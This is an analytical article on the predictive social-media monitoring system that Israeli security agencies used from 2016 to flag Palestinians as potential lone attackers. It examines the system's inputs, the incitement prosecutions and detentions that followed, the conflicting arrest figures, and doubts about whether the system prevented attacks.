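# Israel's algorithmic monitoring of Palestinian social media to predict attacks

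## The 2015–2016 attacks and how the monitoring system chose people

From January 2016 the Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service, and the Israeli army's intelligence branch used software to score how likely individual Palestinians in the West Bank and East Jerusalem were to attack Israelis. The scores drew largely on Facebook activity. The two agencies were looking for lone attackers, who neither belong to an armed group nor take orders from one. Officials usually call them "lone wolves". Analysts reviewed the high scores and chose whom to warn, whom to report to the Palestinian Authority and whom to arrest.

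Israel has occupied both territories since the 1967 war and tries West Bank Palestinians in military courts. The Palestinian Authority, created under the peace accords of the 1990s, polices the main Palestinian towns and shares intelligence with the Shin Bet.

On 3 October 2015 a young Palestinian, Mohanad Halabi, stabbed two Israelis to death in Jerusalem. Chorev's Tel Aviv University study, *The Wave of Lone Wolf Attacks in Israel*, counts about 340 lone attacks over the next twelve months, in which 39 victims and 160 attackers died. Yaari's *How Israel Catches Lone Wolves* (2017) covers a year starting in mid-September and lists 252 stabbings, 107 shootings and 47 car-rammings, with 40 Israelis and 247 Palestinians dead. About 150 of those Palestinians were assailants, and most of the others died in riots and clashes. Yaari thought 1,500 a safe figure for the Palestinian wounded. *The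 Facebook arrests*, a 2017 investigation by the Israeli newspaper Haaretz reposted by the French academics' association AURDIP, cites a figure of 15,000 from the UN's humanitarian office, over a somewhat longer period.

The attackers were young, 21 on average by Chorev's count. The Shin Bet examined 60 attacks from October 2015 and found that the attackers had no clear ideology or affiliation, and that 91% were male, 86% were single and 82% were between 16 and 24. Ramati obtained the agency's report under Israel's freedom of information law for the doctoral thesis *Do Algorithms Dream Up Electric Terrorists?* (2025).

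Israeli intelligence had concentrated on organisations. The Shin Bet relied on a very large network of informers, and Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, intercepted calls and messages. Lappin explains in *Israel’s Latest Weapon Against Lone Terrorists* that an organised cell leaves evidence when it gives instructions by phone, transfers money, and buys chemicals and weapons. A twenty-year-old acting alone with a kitchen knife had no commander whom an informer might know, and the Shin Bet often had no file on him. Ramati reports that one army commander compared the result to stopping every attack on the goalkeeper's line.

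### Who has described the system

Almost everything publicly known about the monitoring system comes from people who ran it. The army was the first to discuss it publicly, in July 2016, when an intelligence officer described the system to journalists at an army base. Haaretz kept a recording. An undated army web page from about the same time, IDF's *How Can We Prevent the Next “Lone Wolf” Attack?*, contains much of the same information, and Lappin wrote about the Shin Bet's algorithms that August. Ramati mistakenly dates the first public disclosure to a speech by the head of the Shin Bet in 2018, two years after the army's briefing.

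The system's builders later discussed it publicly. Arik Barbing, a former head of the Shin Bet's cyber division, gave an interview for Israel Hayom's *Finding terrorist needles in the Internet haystack* (2019). He also co-wrote *The Shin Bet's Handling of Lone Wolf Terrorism* (Berbing and Glik, 2019), an article in an army journal that spells his name differently. It describes lone attackers as a huge and unexpected challenge that pushed the agency onto social media. Sason Elia, who ran the agency's information technology division, spoke to an Israeli news site in 2020. Yossi Sariel, an officer in military intelligence, wrote a chapter about the system in a 2021 book that he signed Y.S. Ramati quotes all of them at length and points out that Barbing and Elia now work for a security company that sells similar products.

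The accounts of two retired Shin Bet agents provide a partial check on those of their former chiefs. Ramati interviewed the agents in April 2022 and calls them DB and BC. DB was a senior analyst who worked on the system from the beginning, and BC commanded a district near Ramallah and helped to assess the system's output. Both were warier about the results than Barbing or Elia, but DB was careful to elaborate only on matters that were already public. Ramati himself used to defend Palestinians in the military courts, and he writes that he started out suspicious of the security forces. He had also arranged to interview a former soldier who helped to create the system, but the war that began in October 2023 prevented it.

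Haaretz removed passages about how the system works from its article at the request of the military censor. The army complained that the article presented the briefing inaccurately and out of context, but did not answer when the newspaper asked where it had done so.

Guy Caspi, chief executive of the Israeli firm Fifth Dimension, told Haaretz that only his company and the American firm Palantir supplied predictive intelligence systems to Israeli security organisations. Palantir did not comment. Caspi did not claim that either company built the Shin Bet's system for lone attackers, which the officials describe as the joint work of the Shin Bet and military intelligence. He said buyers can set how many false positives they will accept, meaning people flagged as future attackers who would not have attacked, and that intelligence organisations do not care about "2 or 3 percent". If he meant a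 share of everyone screened, that would be 4,000 to 6,000 people in a population of 200,000.

### From a profile to 200,000 people

The work began with past attackers, most of whom were dead. According to the briefing officer, dozens of intelligence officers used the attackers' age, place of residence, psychological state and posts to build three or four general profiles. Most of the people in these profiles were under 25. Around 40% had personal troubles, and the officers presumed that they wanted martyrdom as an honourable form of suicide. Barbing later estimated that about 60% of attackers, and close to 90% of the women, had mainly personal motives. Yaari traces roughly half of the attackers to six places, including Qabatya, the Kalandiya refugee camp and a few neighbourhoods of Hebron.

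The psychological part drew on interviews with surviving attackers, which were thin evidence. By Ramati's count, only 22 attackers from the first three months had survived, and only five of them had hurt anyone. The others had set out to attack and failed, or soldiers had found them at a checkpoint with something that could serve as a weapon. One boy walked up to a checkpoint, laid a knife on the ground and raised his hands. He told the police that he wanted to go to prison. The Shin Bet's statistics count a person caught at a checkpoint with a knife as a stabbing attack, but it is doubtful how much he could teach the agency about attackers.

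Analysts then used the profile to narrow the population. DB told Ramati that they filtered for men aged 16 to 25 who were on social media, had no organisational ties and came from districts with a lot of violence. That left around 200,000 people. The system classed as Palestinian any Arabic speaker who lived in Israel or the occupied territories, outside Gaza, and did not hold Israeli citizenship. This definition included most Palestinians in East Jerusalem but excluded Palestinian citizens of Israel. The briefing officer said the agencies did not use the system to look for Jewish attackers either.

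DB's list does not fit a case from March 2016, when Israeli police stopped a taxi on its way to Tapuah Junction, a frequent scene of attacks, and found a knife on a 17-year-old girl from a village near Jenin. The briefing officer said that the system had flagged her because of trouble with her parents and possible depression. Either the filter was never limited to males or someone had widened it by then. According to Yaari, women made up as many as a fifth of the attackers at the height of the wave, and a male-only filter would have missed all of them. Ramati could not determine whether the filter excluded women, though he found none among the defendants whose cases he traces to the system.

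### What the agencies fed into it

The Shin Bet and military intelligence needed a way to distinguish between the people on a list of 200,000 names, so they pooled their information. DB described this as each side exposing "almost everything" to the other. The Shin Bet had information on homes and families, while military intelligence had information on cars, checkpoints and conversations.

| Kind of data | Examples | Who described it |
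|---|---|---|
| Social media | Posts, likes, emojis, new contacts, suspect groups joined, sudden rises or falls in activity | Barbing, in Israel Hayom |
| Messages and calls | Texts, private phone calls | Elia, in Ramati |
| Movement | Checkpoint crossings, who drives which car and where | BC, in Ramati |
| Cameras | Street cameras | Elia, in Ramati |
| Household and family | Who lives in a house, how many computers it has, relatives' links to attacks | BC, in Ramati; the briefing officer, in AURDIP |
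| Security records | Earlier entries on the person, where any existed | The briefing officer, in AURDIP |

Israeli military law lets the Shin Bet take West Bank residents' data from local phone and internet companies without asking a judge, and keep it indefinitely.

It is less clear how much of this material affected the scores. Ramati suspects that the system mostly scanned public Facebook posts and ranked the people who wrote them by a few search terms chosen in advance. This is partly supported by DB's testimony that the ranking depended mainly on the last things a person had done on his computer, usually on Facebook. But the information about the family quarrels and low mood of the girl in the taxi probably did not come from a search for slogans. The army's page also gives the example, unrelated to Facebook, of a person who has not driven for six months and suddenly rents an unregistered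 car. The agencies therefore had broad data and used at least some of it, but the scores seem to have depended mostly on Facebook.

The most common warning sign on Facebook was talk of martyrdom. Some people published farewells, or "wills", before setting out, and others posted photographs of themselves with weapons. Yaari writes that analysts also noticed that many attackers had replaced their profile pictures in the weeks or days before their attacks, so that mourners would have a recent and flattering one. Barbing and DB both mention shaved beards, and the Shin Bet wanted to know at once when a pious man suddenly appeared without his. DB treated a new photograph of that kind as grounds for immediate detention if the person already fitted the other criteria.

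Barbing's explanation for the beard applies to the whole method. The agency had switched from looking for the habits of an enemy organisation to looking for changes in one person's behaviour. Such changes were easier to interpret than opinions, because the relevant opinions were widespread. Ten months before Bahaʾ ʿAlyan attacked passengers on a Jerusalem bus in the autumn of 2015, he posted "ten commandments for every martyr". The post drew 39,000 likes, Chorev reports, and some later attackers shared it before their attacks. Almost none of the people who liked it carried out an attack. The vocabulary is also easy to misread, because Hebrew speakers use *shahid*, the Arabic for martyr, for suicide attackers, whereas Palestinians use it for anyone killed by Israelis, and for some others.

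Some attackers gave no such sign. In February 2016 the Shin Bet submitted an expert opinion to a military court on 156 lone attacks from the previous year. It had found social media accounts for the attackers in 115 cases, and "abnormal and extreme" statements on 73 Facebook profiles. The agency presented this as 70% of the profiles, but it is 47% of all the attacks, so a system that searched posts for extreme statements would have found nothing in more than half the cases.

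People who studied the attackers also disagree about whether there was a plan to detect. Chorev found that many attackers had talked with their online communities for months, and he doubts that they acted on impulse. The briefing officer, by contrast, said that a week before the attack "the kid doesn't know that he is a terrorist ...". The posts recorded an intention as it formed if Chorev is right, but if the officer is right, the software could at best identify young men in a certain state of mind, most of whom would never have attacked. The army concedes on its own page that most people who fit the profile never do.

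### Learning from past attackers

Elia had two months to deliver the system, and both retired agents say it began operating in mid-January 2016. The developers gave the software the data they had on the lone attackers of late 2015: their social media feeds, their movements before the attacks and any other patterns the analysts had noticed. By Ramati's count, the data covered 149 people and 138 attacks, comprising 67 stabbings, 54 shootings and 17 car-rammings.

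The 149 attackers were a small and very mixed group for a statistical model to learn from. A man who fires a rifle at an army post from a distance hopes to escape, while a man who runs at soldiers with a knife can expect to die. Some of the 149 had acted in pairs. Yaari describes small squads that scouted their targets before some of the shootings, and their members may have had little in common online with a teenager in despair. The more the attackers differed, the less a model could find that they all shared, apart from being young, Palestinian and angry, which was also true of a great many others in the pool.

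A model of this kind also needs counterexamples. DB recalled supplying "some examples of profiles of non-individual attackers" as a negative sample, which could mean either ordinary people who attacked nobody or attackers who belonged to organisations. If it meant the second, the software would have learned to tell a lone attacker from a Hamas member, which is of little help in telling a lone attacker from his classmates. No official has said what sort of model it was or which signals it weighted most heavily.

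The system produced a threat score. Barbing and his co-author wrote that the agency had previously judged people only by whether they belonged to a terrorist organisation, but now rated everyone under observation. They wrote that the difficulty was to separate real threats from hatred that was "just talk". Elia said that half a million people had written that they wanted to kill Jews, and that anyone above a certain score was probably a lone attacker. His half million is more than twice the number of people DB and BC say the system covered, so it is best taken as a figure of speech.

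### The analyst, the feedback and the length of the list

The insiders disagree most about what happened after a high score. Elia described a nearly automatic response, in which an alert mobilized the air force, the police and his own task force, and a terrorist was stopped on ten minutes' warning. Nobody else describes it that way. Barbing told Israel Hayom that at the end of the process an analyst always judged how dangerous the young person was and recommended an arrest, a summons or a call to the parents. DB, BC and Sariel's book agree with him. So does the briefing officer, who spoke of almost daily "risk management sit downs" and said that one could not arrest everyone who had once wondered about stabbing a soldier. Elia was speaking in 2020, so he may have been describing a later version of the system, or he may have had the rare urgent alert in mind. For 2016, the testimony mostly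 supports human review.

Human review can still be shallow. DB said the software was at first "shooting all over the place", producing dozens of alerts a day, most of them irrelevant. BC said his task was to find the people who had ranked high by mistake; he and his colleagues approved the rest for one action or another. An analyst who works this way assumes a name belongs on the list unless there is a reason to remove it.

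The analysts' decisions then went back into the software, each with a mark for how relevant the alert had been. "We continued teaching it all the time what we were really looking for," BC said. DB agreed that relevance improved. But the software could learn from these marks only which people analysts found worrying, not which people would attack. If the Shin Bet telephoned or jailed a young man and he then attacked no one, nobody could know whether he would have done so otherwise. If analysts worried too much about religious verses and too little about rented cars, their marks would push the scores further the same way, the next list would look better to them, and the error would grow. Attacks by people the system had missed could have corrected this, but the two agents mention only the analysts' marks.

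DB said that the number of alerts hardly changed, however good they became. Whether the West Bank was tense or quiet, "it was still giving us twenty names" of people supposedly ready to attack. Ramati thinks this suggests that the software did not adapt to events and perhaps did not learn at all. More simply, the system may have ranked everyone and passed on the top names, up to the number the analysts could handle. This is an inference that neither agent proposed. Elia's fixed score would instead produce a long list in a bad week and a short one, or none, in a good week.

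With a cut-off by rank, a name on the list meant only that the person had scored higher than almost everyone else at that moment. The twentieth person on the list in a quiet month might have been a weaker case than the person who would have ranked fiftieth in October 2015, when there was no list, but the analyst would have seen no difference.

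## What happened to people the system flagged

Most of the people who worried the analysts got a phone call from a Shin Bet agent. DB recalled to Ramati that the agent would tell the young man, "we know what you are doing and we are watching you". DB thought a call was often sufficient. At other times the agency went to the parents. Barbing reasoned that a person acting alone is difficult to deter, so the agency should deter his family and the people around him, who would then stop him. Capital FM's *Israeli experience shows challenge in stopping lone wolf attacks* (2016) cites an army official who described a milder option, which was just to keep watching.

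Harel (2017), in *Israeli Monitoring of Social Media Thwarts Terror Attacks by 2,200 Palestinians*, reports that the Shin Bet and military intelligence said they had stopped 2,200 people in less than a year. Israel arrested more than 400 of them, the Palestinian Authority arrested a similar number, and the remaining 1,400 or so received warnings. Leach (2017), in *400 Palestinians detained in under a year for social media activity*, presumed that many of these warnings were interrogations after soldiers had broken into homes before dawn, though she gives no example.

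When the Shin Bet passed a name to the Palestinian Authority, the Authority's officers would usually detain the man and "talk with him for a few days". BC said the Authority was reluctant at first but came to see that the arrests helped it keep control. According to Human Rights Watch's *Born Without Civil Rights* (2019), the Authority's forces systematically torture detainees, so for some people those few days may have been worse than an Israeli arrest.

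The army arrested the others, generally at night. It could hold a Palestinian for four to eight days before he saw a judge. The Shin Bet and then the police questioned him, and most cases went on to a military court. The harshest response was administrative detention, in which a military commander orders someone imprisoned without charge or trial, based on mostly secret evidence. The commander can keep renewing the order.

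DB estimated that 5% of some 2,000 flagged people, or about 100, faced charges. If so, roughly 300 of the 400 arrests by Israel that Harel reported led to no charge. Israel presumably released those people after questioning or held them in administrative detention.

### Why the charge was incitement

No attack had taken place, and a court cannot convict people of crimes they have not yet committed, as Journalismfund Europe, which helped pay for the Haaretz investigation, points out. Article 251 of the army's main security order gave prosecutors another charge. Under that article, trying to influence public opinion in a way that "may harm public peace or public order" is an offence with a maximum sentence of ten years. The article also covers publishing praise or sympathy for a hostile organisation and showing support for one in public with a flag, slogan or song. Under a neighbouring article,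 a "hostile organisation" can be a single person who aims to harm Israeli security, so praising a dead lone attacker can be an offence.

Israeli civil courts, which try Palestinians from East Jerusalem as well as Israeli citizens, apply a narrower law. Addameer's *Arrests on charges of “incitement” on social media platforms*, a paper by a Palestinian prisoners' rights group, quotes the law, which requires a "real possibility" that the publication will lead to violence and sets a maximum sentence of five years. The military courts do not require a real possibility of violence. Their president, Nethanel Benisho, ruled in 2016 that the law should forbid inciting behaviour even if nothing results from it. Prosecutors could therefore win a conviction against someone whose posts almost nobody had read.

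Maurice Hirsch, the chief military prosecutor in the West Bank until 2016, told Haaretz that prosecutors had to exhaust the criminal route before turning to administrative detention. If a suspect's posts could support an incitement charge, he said, they brought one, even when they suspected he might carry out an attack. Hirsch compared someone who "likes" a post to a listener nodding at a speaker in Hyde Park, and said someone who shares it comes closer to being the inciter himself.

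Ramati first came across the practice on 25 February 2016, while waiting for his clients in a military courtroom near Ramallah. A father asked him to represent his son Sohaib, a shy 19-year-old whom soldiers had taken from his home five days earlier. The police had questioned Sohaib once, about planning an attack, which he denied. He was charged instead with incitement for five Facebook posts praising dead attackers, each with between five and twenty likes. He also posted pictures of sports cars, and had forty Facebook friends, most of them apparently relatives.

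Ramati told the judge that the case must be a mistake. The judge, a property lawyer on reserve duty, looked at the file again and said "it's an artificial intelligence case", adding that he had already had a few that week. The prosecutor stood up and stared at him. The judge said this was not relevant now and refused bail. Ramati wrote this account from memory in 2020, but it is unusually direct evidence because an official connected a particular defendant to the software.

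### The 104 indictments

In 2021, Ramati filed a freedom of information request for the army's indictments to find other cases like Sohaib's. The army answered that someone would have to search 6,000 files by hand. But court testimony from the military courts' own technical officer showed that staff could filter the files by keyword, and the judge ordered the army to hand over the indictments. The state appealed, now arguing that disclosure would violate the Palestinian defendants' privacy. It withdrew the appeal after a Supreme Court hearing, and in December 2023 Ramati received 254 indictments dating from March 2015 to March 2017.

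He removed those that predated the monitoring system and those in which a witness had informed on the defendant before the arrest. That left 154, all with an incitement charge and a mention of Facebook. But the army had also assigned Arabic-speaking soldiers to search Facebook for influential inciters, and prosecutors charged those people under the same article. Ramati separated the two groups by three features:

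| Feature | Inciters whom soldiers found | People Ramati attributes to the system |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Often over 1,000 friends, plus followers (26,262 in one case) | A few hundred friends at most |
| Posts and reactions | Many posts, widely liked (one indictment lists 44, each with at least 600 likes) | Few posts, little noticed (one indictment rests on a single post with ten likes) |
| Content and timing | Calls to action, news of attacks | The writer's own feelings, martyrdom or weapons, often just before the arrest |

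To be assigned to a group, an indictment needed two of the three features and no clear sign of the other group. Ramati attributed 104 indictments (67.5%, misprinted in the thesis as 64%) to the system and 41 to the soldiers, and left nine undecided. He acknowledges that he could not check the result against an outside source. It is consistent with DB's estimate of about 100 people charged, although DB was using round numbers.

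Facebook users could also end up in court over posts found after they were arrested for something else. Fadi Qawasmi, a lawyer who defends Palestinians in the military courts, told Haaretz that interrogators had begun to ask detainees for the name of their Facebook profile before anything else. VICE's *Israel is now using Facebook posts to jail Palestinians* describes the case of Abed al-Salam al-Masri, a 22-year-old student. Police arrested him on a building site in Nazareth in August 2017 for entering Israel illegally, and an officer then asked to see his Facebook page. Prosecutors added an incitement charge over three posts. One honoured a cousin who had bombed a Jerusalem restaurant in 2001, and another showed a stock photograph of a handgun. An army spokesperson compared this to stopping a driver for a broken tail light and finding contraband in the car.

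A case like al-Masri's could pass Ramati's test even if no software had flagged him, which weakens one of Ramati's findings. Police had arrested 18 of the 104 defendants, but none of the 41 inciters, while they were in Israel without a permit. Ramati suggests that the system treated presence in Israel as a sign of danger, but routine permit checks followed by a look at the detainee's phone would produce the same pattern.

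Ramati then studied the posts in the 104 indictments to work out what the system had been searching for. He collected 614 posts from the month before each arrest, 396 of them text and 218 visual. Of the visual posts, 92 showed earlier attackers, 74 showed weapons, and 45 showed the leaders or emblems of armed organisations, mainly Hamas. In the text, forms of the word "martyr" appeared 305 times, about three times as often as "God". Software that groups posts by meaning put 150 in a cluster about the martyr waiting in heaven, 80 in one about Jerusalem and the Al-Aqsa mosque, and 43 in one about the martyr's mother, whom the writers told not to cry.

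Ramati concludes that the system looked for obscure young men with a strong interest in martyrdom. This reasoning is partly circular, because he had selected the cases for their small accounts and their posts about sacrifice and weapons. Prosecutors had also chosen the posts to prove incitement, so an indictment would not mention a family quarrel or a rented car, even if the software gave it heavy weight.

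He also noticed that the posts often called martyrs "beautiful", which the agencies' profiles had not mentioned, and he suggests that the software may have learned this signal itself. To test that, he would need posts by similar young men whom nobody had flagged. All 104 defendants were male and between 16 and 23, which is better evidence because he did not use age or sex to sort the cases.

### Bail, plea bargains and administrative detention

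These cases moved through the military courts much as others did. The courts convict 99.7% of defendants and keep 95% in custody until the end of the trial. By Ramati's count, defendants in 97 of the 104 cases made plea bargains while in custody, typically accepting nine to twelve months in prison. Judges gave detailed reasons in only seven cases, and six of those decisions concerned bail.

Benisho had interpreted the offence broadly, but his bail decisions took a narrower view of danger, which caused the prosecution trouble. He told judges to consider how strongly a post called for violence, how many people had seen and supported it, and how much influence the writer had. Someone with a hundred friends posed little danger by that standard. He also held that support for a hostile organisation was generally less dangerous than a call to violence.

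Prosecutors responded with the Shin Bet's expert opinion on past attackers. It suggested that the defendants resembled those attackers, but it did not help show that the defendants had influenced anyone. Ramati reads it as the first official disclosure of why the defendants were in custody.

In the case of a defendant named Hamed, Judge Azmon found the opinion logical but unproven. The judge noted that many attackers had posted nothing extreme and suggested other causes, such as television news, the death of a relative or trouble at home. Azmon asked whether the state was simply searching where it was easiest to look, and whether prosecutions would push angry young people into channels that were harder to watch. The judge did not ask why the state charged people with incitement if it feared they would attack.

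The ruling did not help later defendants. "We did not care how they were arrested," BC said of the Shin Bet's attitude. The prosecution still filed an incitement charge first, and it appealed if a judge granted bail. If it lost the appeal, it asked for time to obtain an administrative detention order. In one case Benisho agreed that the defendant had few readers and no special influence and upheld his release, but delayed it for 72 hours so that the army could consider detaining him without trial.

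Defence lawyers stopped asking for bail because administrative detention, unlike a prison sentence, may have no end date. Only five of the 104 defendants got bail, all before the Hamed ruling. Those who went into administrative detention spent four to twelve months there. Al-Masri served his prison term but, according to Addameer, received a four-month detention order on the day of his release, without any new interrogation.

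The army was already using administrative detention over Facebook posts before the monitoring system started. Su'ad Zariqat, a 29-year-old widow from near Hebron, told Haaretz that soldiers arrested her on 2 December 2015. She said they showed her a post with a picture of her husband, who had died in an accident in Israel in 2010, and the words "May God unite us in heaven". The interrogator seemed worried by a word related to *shahid*. The army held her for eight months. She had served a prison term in 2008 for contact with hostile organisations, and her detention file was secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much the post mattered.

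Sami Janazreh, a 43-year-old from a refugee camp near Hebron, was put in administrative detention in November 2015 and went on hunger strike to learn what he was accused of. After 71 days, he said, the authorities told him he would stand trial for incitement instead, and his indictment consisted of screenshots from Facebook. The system cannot have flagged either of them if it started in January 2016. In both cases the army also used detention without trial first, the reverse of the order Hirsch described.

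### How many arrests there were

The published totals cover different things, and several overlap. Al-Monitor's *How Israel justifies increased arrest rate of Palestinians* (2016) counts only arrests for incitement on Facebook. Adalah, an Arab legal centre in Israel, gives a figure for about the same months that also includes threats and Arab citizens of Israel. Many of the later totals come from Addameer, including one in its *Daring to Post* and one that Arab America attributes jointly to Addameer and Adalah. APC, an internet rights network, gives the same total for 2017 as Addameer.

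| Total | What it counts | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | Arrests for incitement on Facebook | October–December 2015 | Al-Monitor |
| About 400 | Arrests for incitement and threats, including Arab Israelis | Last months of 2015 | Adalah, in Capital FM |
| Over 200 | Arrests for alleged incitement | From October 2015 | Addameer |
| About 400 | Arrests for social media activity | From October 2015 | Arab America |
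| Over 400 | Israeli arrests of suspected future attackers | Under a year, to April 2017 | Harel |
| About 300 | Arrests over posts | 2017 | Addameer; APC |
| 470 | People imprisoned for incitement on social media | 2015 to early 2018 | Addameer, in VICE |
| 650 | Arrests over posts | 2017–2018 | Addameer, in Human Rights Watch |
| 358 | Military prosecutions for incitement of any kind | July 2014–June 2019 | The army, in Human Rights Watch |

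The army's 358 prosecutions in five years are far fewer than the 650 arrests Addameer counted in two years. Some of those arrested would have gone to civil courts in Jerusalem, and others would have been placed in administrative detention or released.

A still larger figure, 800, is probably a mistake. Al-Shabaka's *Surveillance of Palestinians and the Fight for Digital Rights*, a brief from October 2017, reports that Israel had arrested that many Palestinians over their posts. Nadim Nashif, who co-wrote it, repeats the figure in openDemocracy's *The Israeli algorithm criminalizing Palestinians for online dissent*. Neither text gives a source, but the brief refers to Haaretz's reporting from that year that Israel and the Palestinian Authority had each arrested about 400 people. The 800 is most likely the sum of the two, with the Authority's arrests wrongly attributed to Israel. It could also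 combine Harel's 400 with an older count of 400 over two years that Leach mentions, in which case some people are counted twice.

### Criticisms and official replies

Nashif, who directs the Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh, argues that jailing people on a probability calculated by a machine violates their rights even if it deters attacks. Yisrael Katz, Israel's intelligence minister at the time, acknowledged to Haaretz that some of those arrested might not have decided to attack. He called them "borderline cases" and said that preventing terrorism was worth it.

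The army replied that it files incitement charges when it has evidence of "severe language that incites to terror and grave violence". This is legally fair, since Article 251 covers many of the posts. But by Hirsch's own account, prosecutors also charged people with incitement because they suspected them of something else.

Hanan Ashrawi, a senior Palestinian official, called the profiling "horrific" and said it violated the rights to privacy and due process. Gilad Erdan, then Israel's public security minister, replied in Inquirer News' *Israeli authorities foil Palestinian attacks through social media monitoring* (2018) that judges must approve every arrest. His office added that the police quickly release people they have misidentified. Erdan was describing a team in his ministry that also looked for suspects among Arab citizens of Israel. His answer about judges does not apply to the West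 Bank, where soldiers can arrest people without a judge's prior approval and bring them before one days later.

The army told Haaretz that administrative detention orders follow a careful examination of the information and "are subject to judicial review". The judges who review them see secret evidence that the detainee and his lawyer cannot, so if an order is based on a misread post, nobody in the courtroom can explain what the post meant. Ramati puts a detainee's chance of overturning an order at close to zero.

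Yonatan Mendel, a scholar of Arabic, told Haaretz that the courts' Hebrew translations are often incriminating because they ignore context. *Intifada*, for example, suggests violence to Israelis but can mean a peaceful demonstration in Arabic. In the best-known case, which was heard in a civil court, Dareen Tatour, a poet and Palestinian citizen of Israel, went to prison over a poem. Addameer reports that the translator had turned "martyr" into "terrorist". The martyrs in the poem included two young Palestinians whom Jewish extremists had killed. In another case, VICE reports, police arrested a worker over a mistranslated "good morning" and released him when they realised the mistake. Translation does not explain every case, since about 27 of the images in Ramati's sample showed a bloodstained knife.

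Other Palestinians stopped posting. A journalist in Ramallah told Human Rights Watch that she had "no idea" what counted as incitement and had become afraid to write online. The organisation argues that an offence this vague breaks international law because people cannot know what it forbids. Soldiers arrested Hiran Jaradat in July 2016, two months after other soldiers shot his brother dead. His brother had Down syndrome. Interrogators asked Jaradat whether he wanted revenge, and he said no. His indictment listed 33 posts, and Haaretz found that two of them supported violence. Jaradat said he would be more careful in future.

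An army spokesperson told VICE that the army did not want to stifle free speech and was concerned only with calls for violence and speech linked to terrorism. But DB thought it was useful that people became more careful once they knew the Shin Bet was reading their pages.

Critics also object that Israel rarely prosecutes incitement in Hebrew. Some overstate this. openDemocracy published Nashif's claim that Israel does not punish its Jewish residents for their posts at all, although he told VICE that there were "just a few cases". The figures in AURDIP's repost still show a wide gap. An Israeli foundation counted 175,000 calls for violence in Hebrew in the year to May 2016, half of them against Arabs, yet Israeli police data show nearly three times as many incitement indictments against Arabs as against Jews. The army stressed to Haaretz that attacks had followed exposure to inciting content.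 That might explain why it watched Arabic posts more closely, but not why a Jewish settler and a Palestinian in the West Bank who write the same words face different courts, tests of harm and maximum sentences.

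## Whether the system prevented attacks

Israeli officials have called the monitoring system a success since they began discussing it, but their figures for its results range from a couple of hundred people to several thousand. In *Artificial or Human*, Boaz Ganor (2019), who runs a counter-terrorism institute in Herzliya, collects the claims of Nadav Argaman, who then headed the Shin Bet. For the Associated Press, Federman (2018) reported another figure, given by Gilad Erdan, the public security minister.

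| Who and when | Claim | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shin Bet and military intelligence, April 2017 | 2,200 people identified as considering or planning attacks | About a year | AURDIP |
| Yisrael Katz, intelligence minister, 2017 | Hundreds of attacks prevented | Not stated | AURDIP |
| Argaman, late 2017 | 2,200 potential lone attackers located, then 1,100 | 2016, then 2017 | Ganor |
| Erdan, June 2018 | Over 200 people who confessed to planning attacks | Not stated | Federman |
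| Argaman, June 2018 | Over 400 people arrested for planning lone attacks | First half of 2018 | Ganor |
| Barbing, 2019 | "Hundreds" of attacks stopped | Three years | Ramati |
| Sariel, 2021 | "Tens" of attacks prevented every month | Not stated | Ramati |

DB, the retired Shin Bet analyst, told Ramati that the total depends on what one counts as a stopped attack. It could run to thousands over the years if it includes everyone the agency telephoned after an alert. It is much lower if it includes only people whom Israel or the Palestinian Authority arrested, and lower still if it includes only Israeli arrests. The April 2017 total likewise falls from 2,200 people to about 400 if only Israeli arrests are counted. Sariel's "tens" a month would fit the 400 (about 33 a month) but not the 2,200 (more than 180 a month).

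Some of the figures also changed as sources repeated them. Ramati quotes Argaman as saying that the system had helped to stop 1,100 attacks since the violence began. Ganor writes that the 1,100 were potential attackers whom the agency located in 2017 alone. Ganor's version is more likely, because a total since 2015 could not be smaller than the figure for 2016. Israel365 News' *Israeli Security Services Turn to Data Mining to Anticipate “Unorganized Threats”* (2018) gives 1,400 for 2017 and describes all of them as lone attackers whom Israel had prevented from acting. Ganor also quotes an Israeli news site that reported that 7,000 people met the agencies' criteria in the two years to December 2017. It said that only 200 of them were warned, summoned or, in exceptional cases, arrested, which is hard to reconcile with Israel's 400 arrests in a single year.

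The larger figures cannot be literal counts of attacks. Argaman told parliament that attacks by individuals and independent groups fell from 163 in 2015 to 108 in 2016 and 54 in 2017. If all 2,200 people located in 2016 would otherwise have attacked, Israel would have faced more than 190 attacks a month that year, about three times the number in the worst month of the wave. Ganor advises governments not to measure success by the number of foiled attacks. He warns that an extreme gap between foiled and actual attacks may indicate unjustified "over-foiling".

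Erdan's figure seems firmer because it is based on confessions, but his ministry's team also covered Arab citizens of Israel and groups allegedly inspired by Islamic State. Federman's report gives no names or court cases. The Palestinian official Hanan Ashrawi replied that anyone can be pressured into confessing to anything.

### The girl in the taxi

In the best-documented success, police caught a 17-year-old girl with a knife on her way to Tapuah Junction in March 2016. The Border Police officers who stopped her taxi had received a specific warning about her.

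This is better evidence than any of the totals, because the police acted on an alert about one person and found a weapon on her. But only the briefing officer has linked the alert to the software, and he was presenting the system to the press. He also did not say how many other people the police had searched after an alert without finding anything. By DB's account, most alerts at the time were irrelevant.

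It is also uncertain what would have happened at the junction. *“Lone Wolf” Terrorists* (Berrebi and Weissbrod, 2019), a draft study of 420 attackers, found that security forces stopped about two in five of the women before they could attack, but fewer than one in five of the men. The women who did attack killed nobody. The woman in this case may also have wanted to be arrested, like the boy who laid his knife down at a checkpoint.

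### Arrests rose and attacks fell

Katz thought the overall trend proved the method right, despite his "borderline cases". "Arrests were made, terror attacks went down, that means these are the folks," he told Haaretz. Attacks did fall steeply. The Foreign Ministry counted 80 attempted attacks in October 2015 and fewer than 20 a month from April 2016. Chorev counted an average of 3.3 a month before the rise, 64 in October, and seven or eight a month from April.

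Two other counts cover the period in between. Berrebi and Weissbrod counted stabbings, car-rammings, bombings and close-range shootings, using news reports and the bulletins of a research centre run by Israeli intelligence veterans. The Shin Bet's totals, which Ramati reproduces, also include firebombs.

| Month | Berrebi and Weissbrod | Shin Bet, including firebombs |
|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | 60 | 601 |
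| November 2015 | 36 | 317 |
| December 2015 | 37 | 237 |
| January 2016 (system starts mid-month) | 21 | 165 |
| February 2016 | 25 | 149 |
| March 2016 | 27 | 116 |
| April 2016 | 8 | 110 |
| May 2016 | 10 | 84 |

All four counts peak in October, three months before the system started. By December the Shin Bet's total had fallen by 61%, and Berrebi and Weissbrod's by 38%. Their count then rose slightly in the system's first two full months, before dropping by 70% in April. DB said the agency regarded any attacker it had not known about beforehand as a failure, and until February it had "mainly failures".

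DB remembered the alerts improving gradually, and gradual improvement does not easily explain such a sudden drop in April. It is still possible that the software needed time to learn from the analysts' marks and became effective that month.

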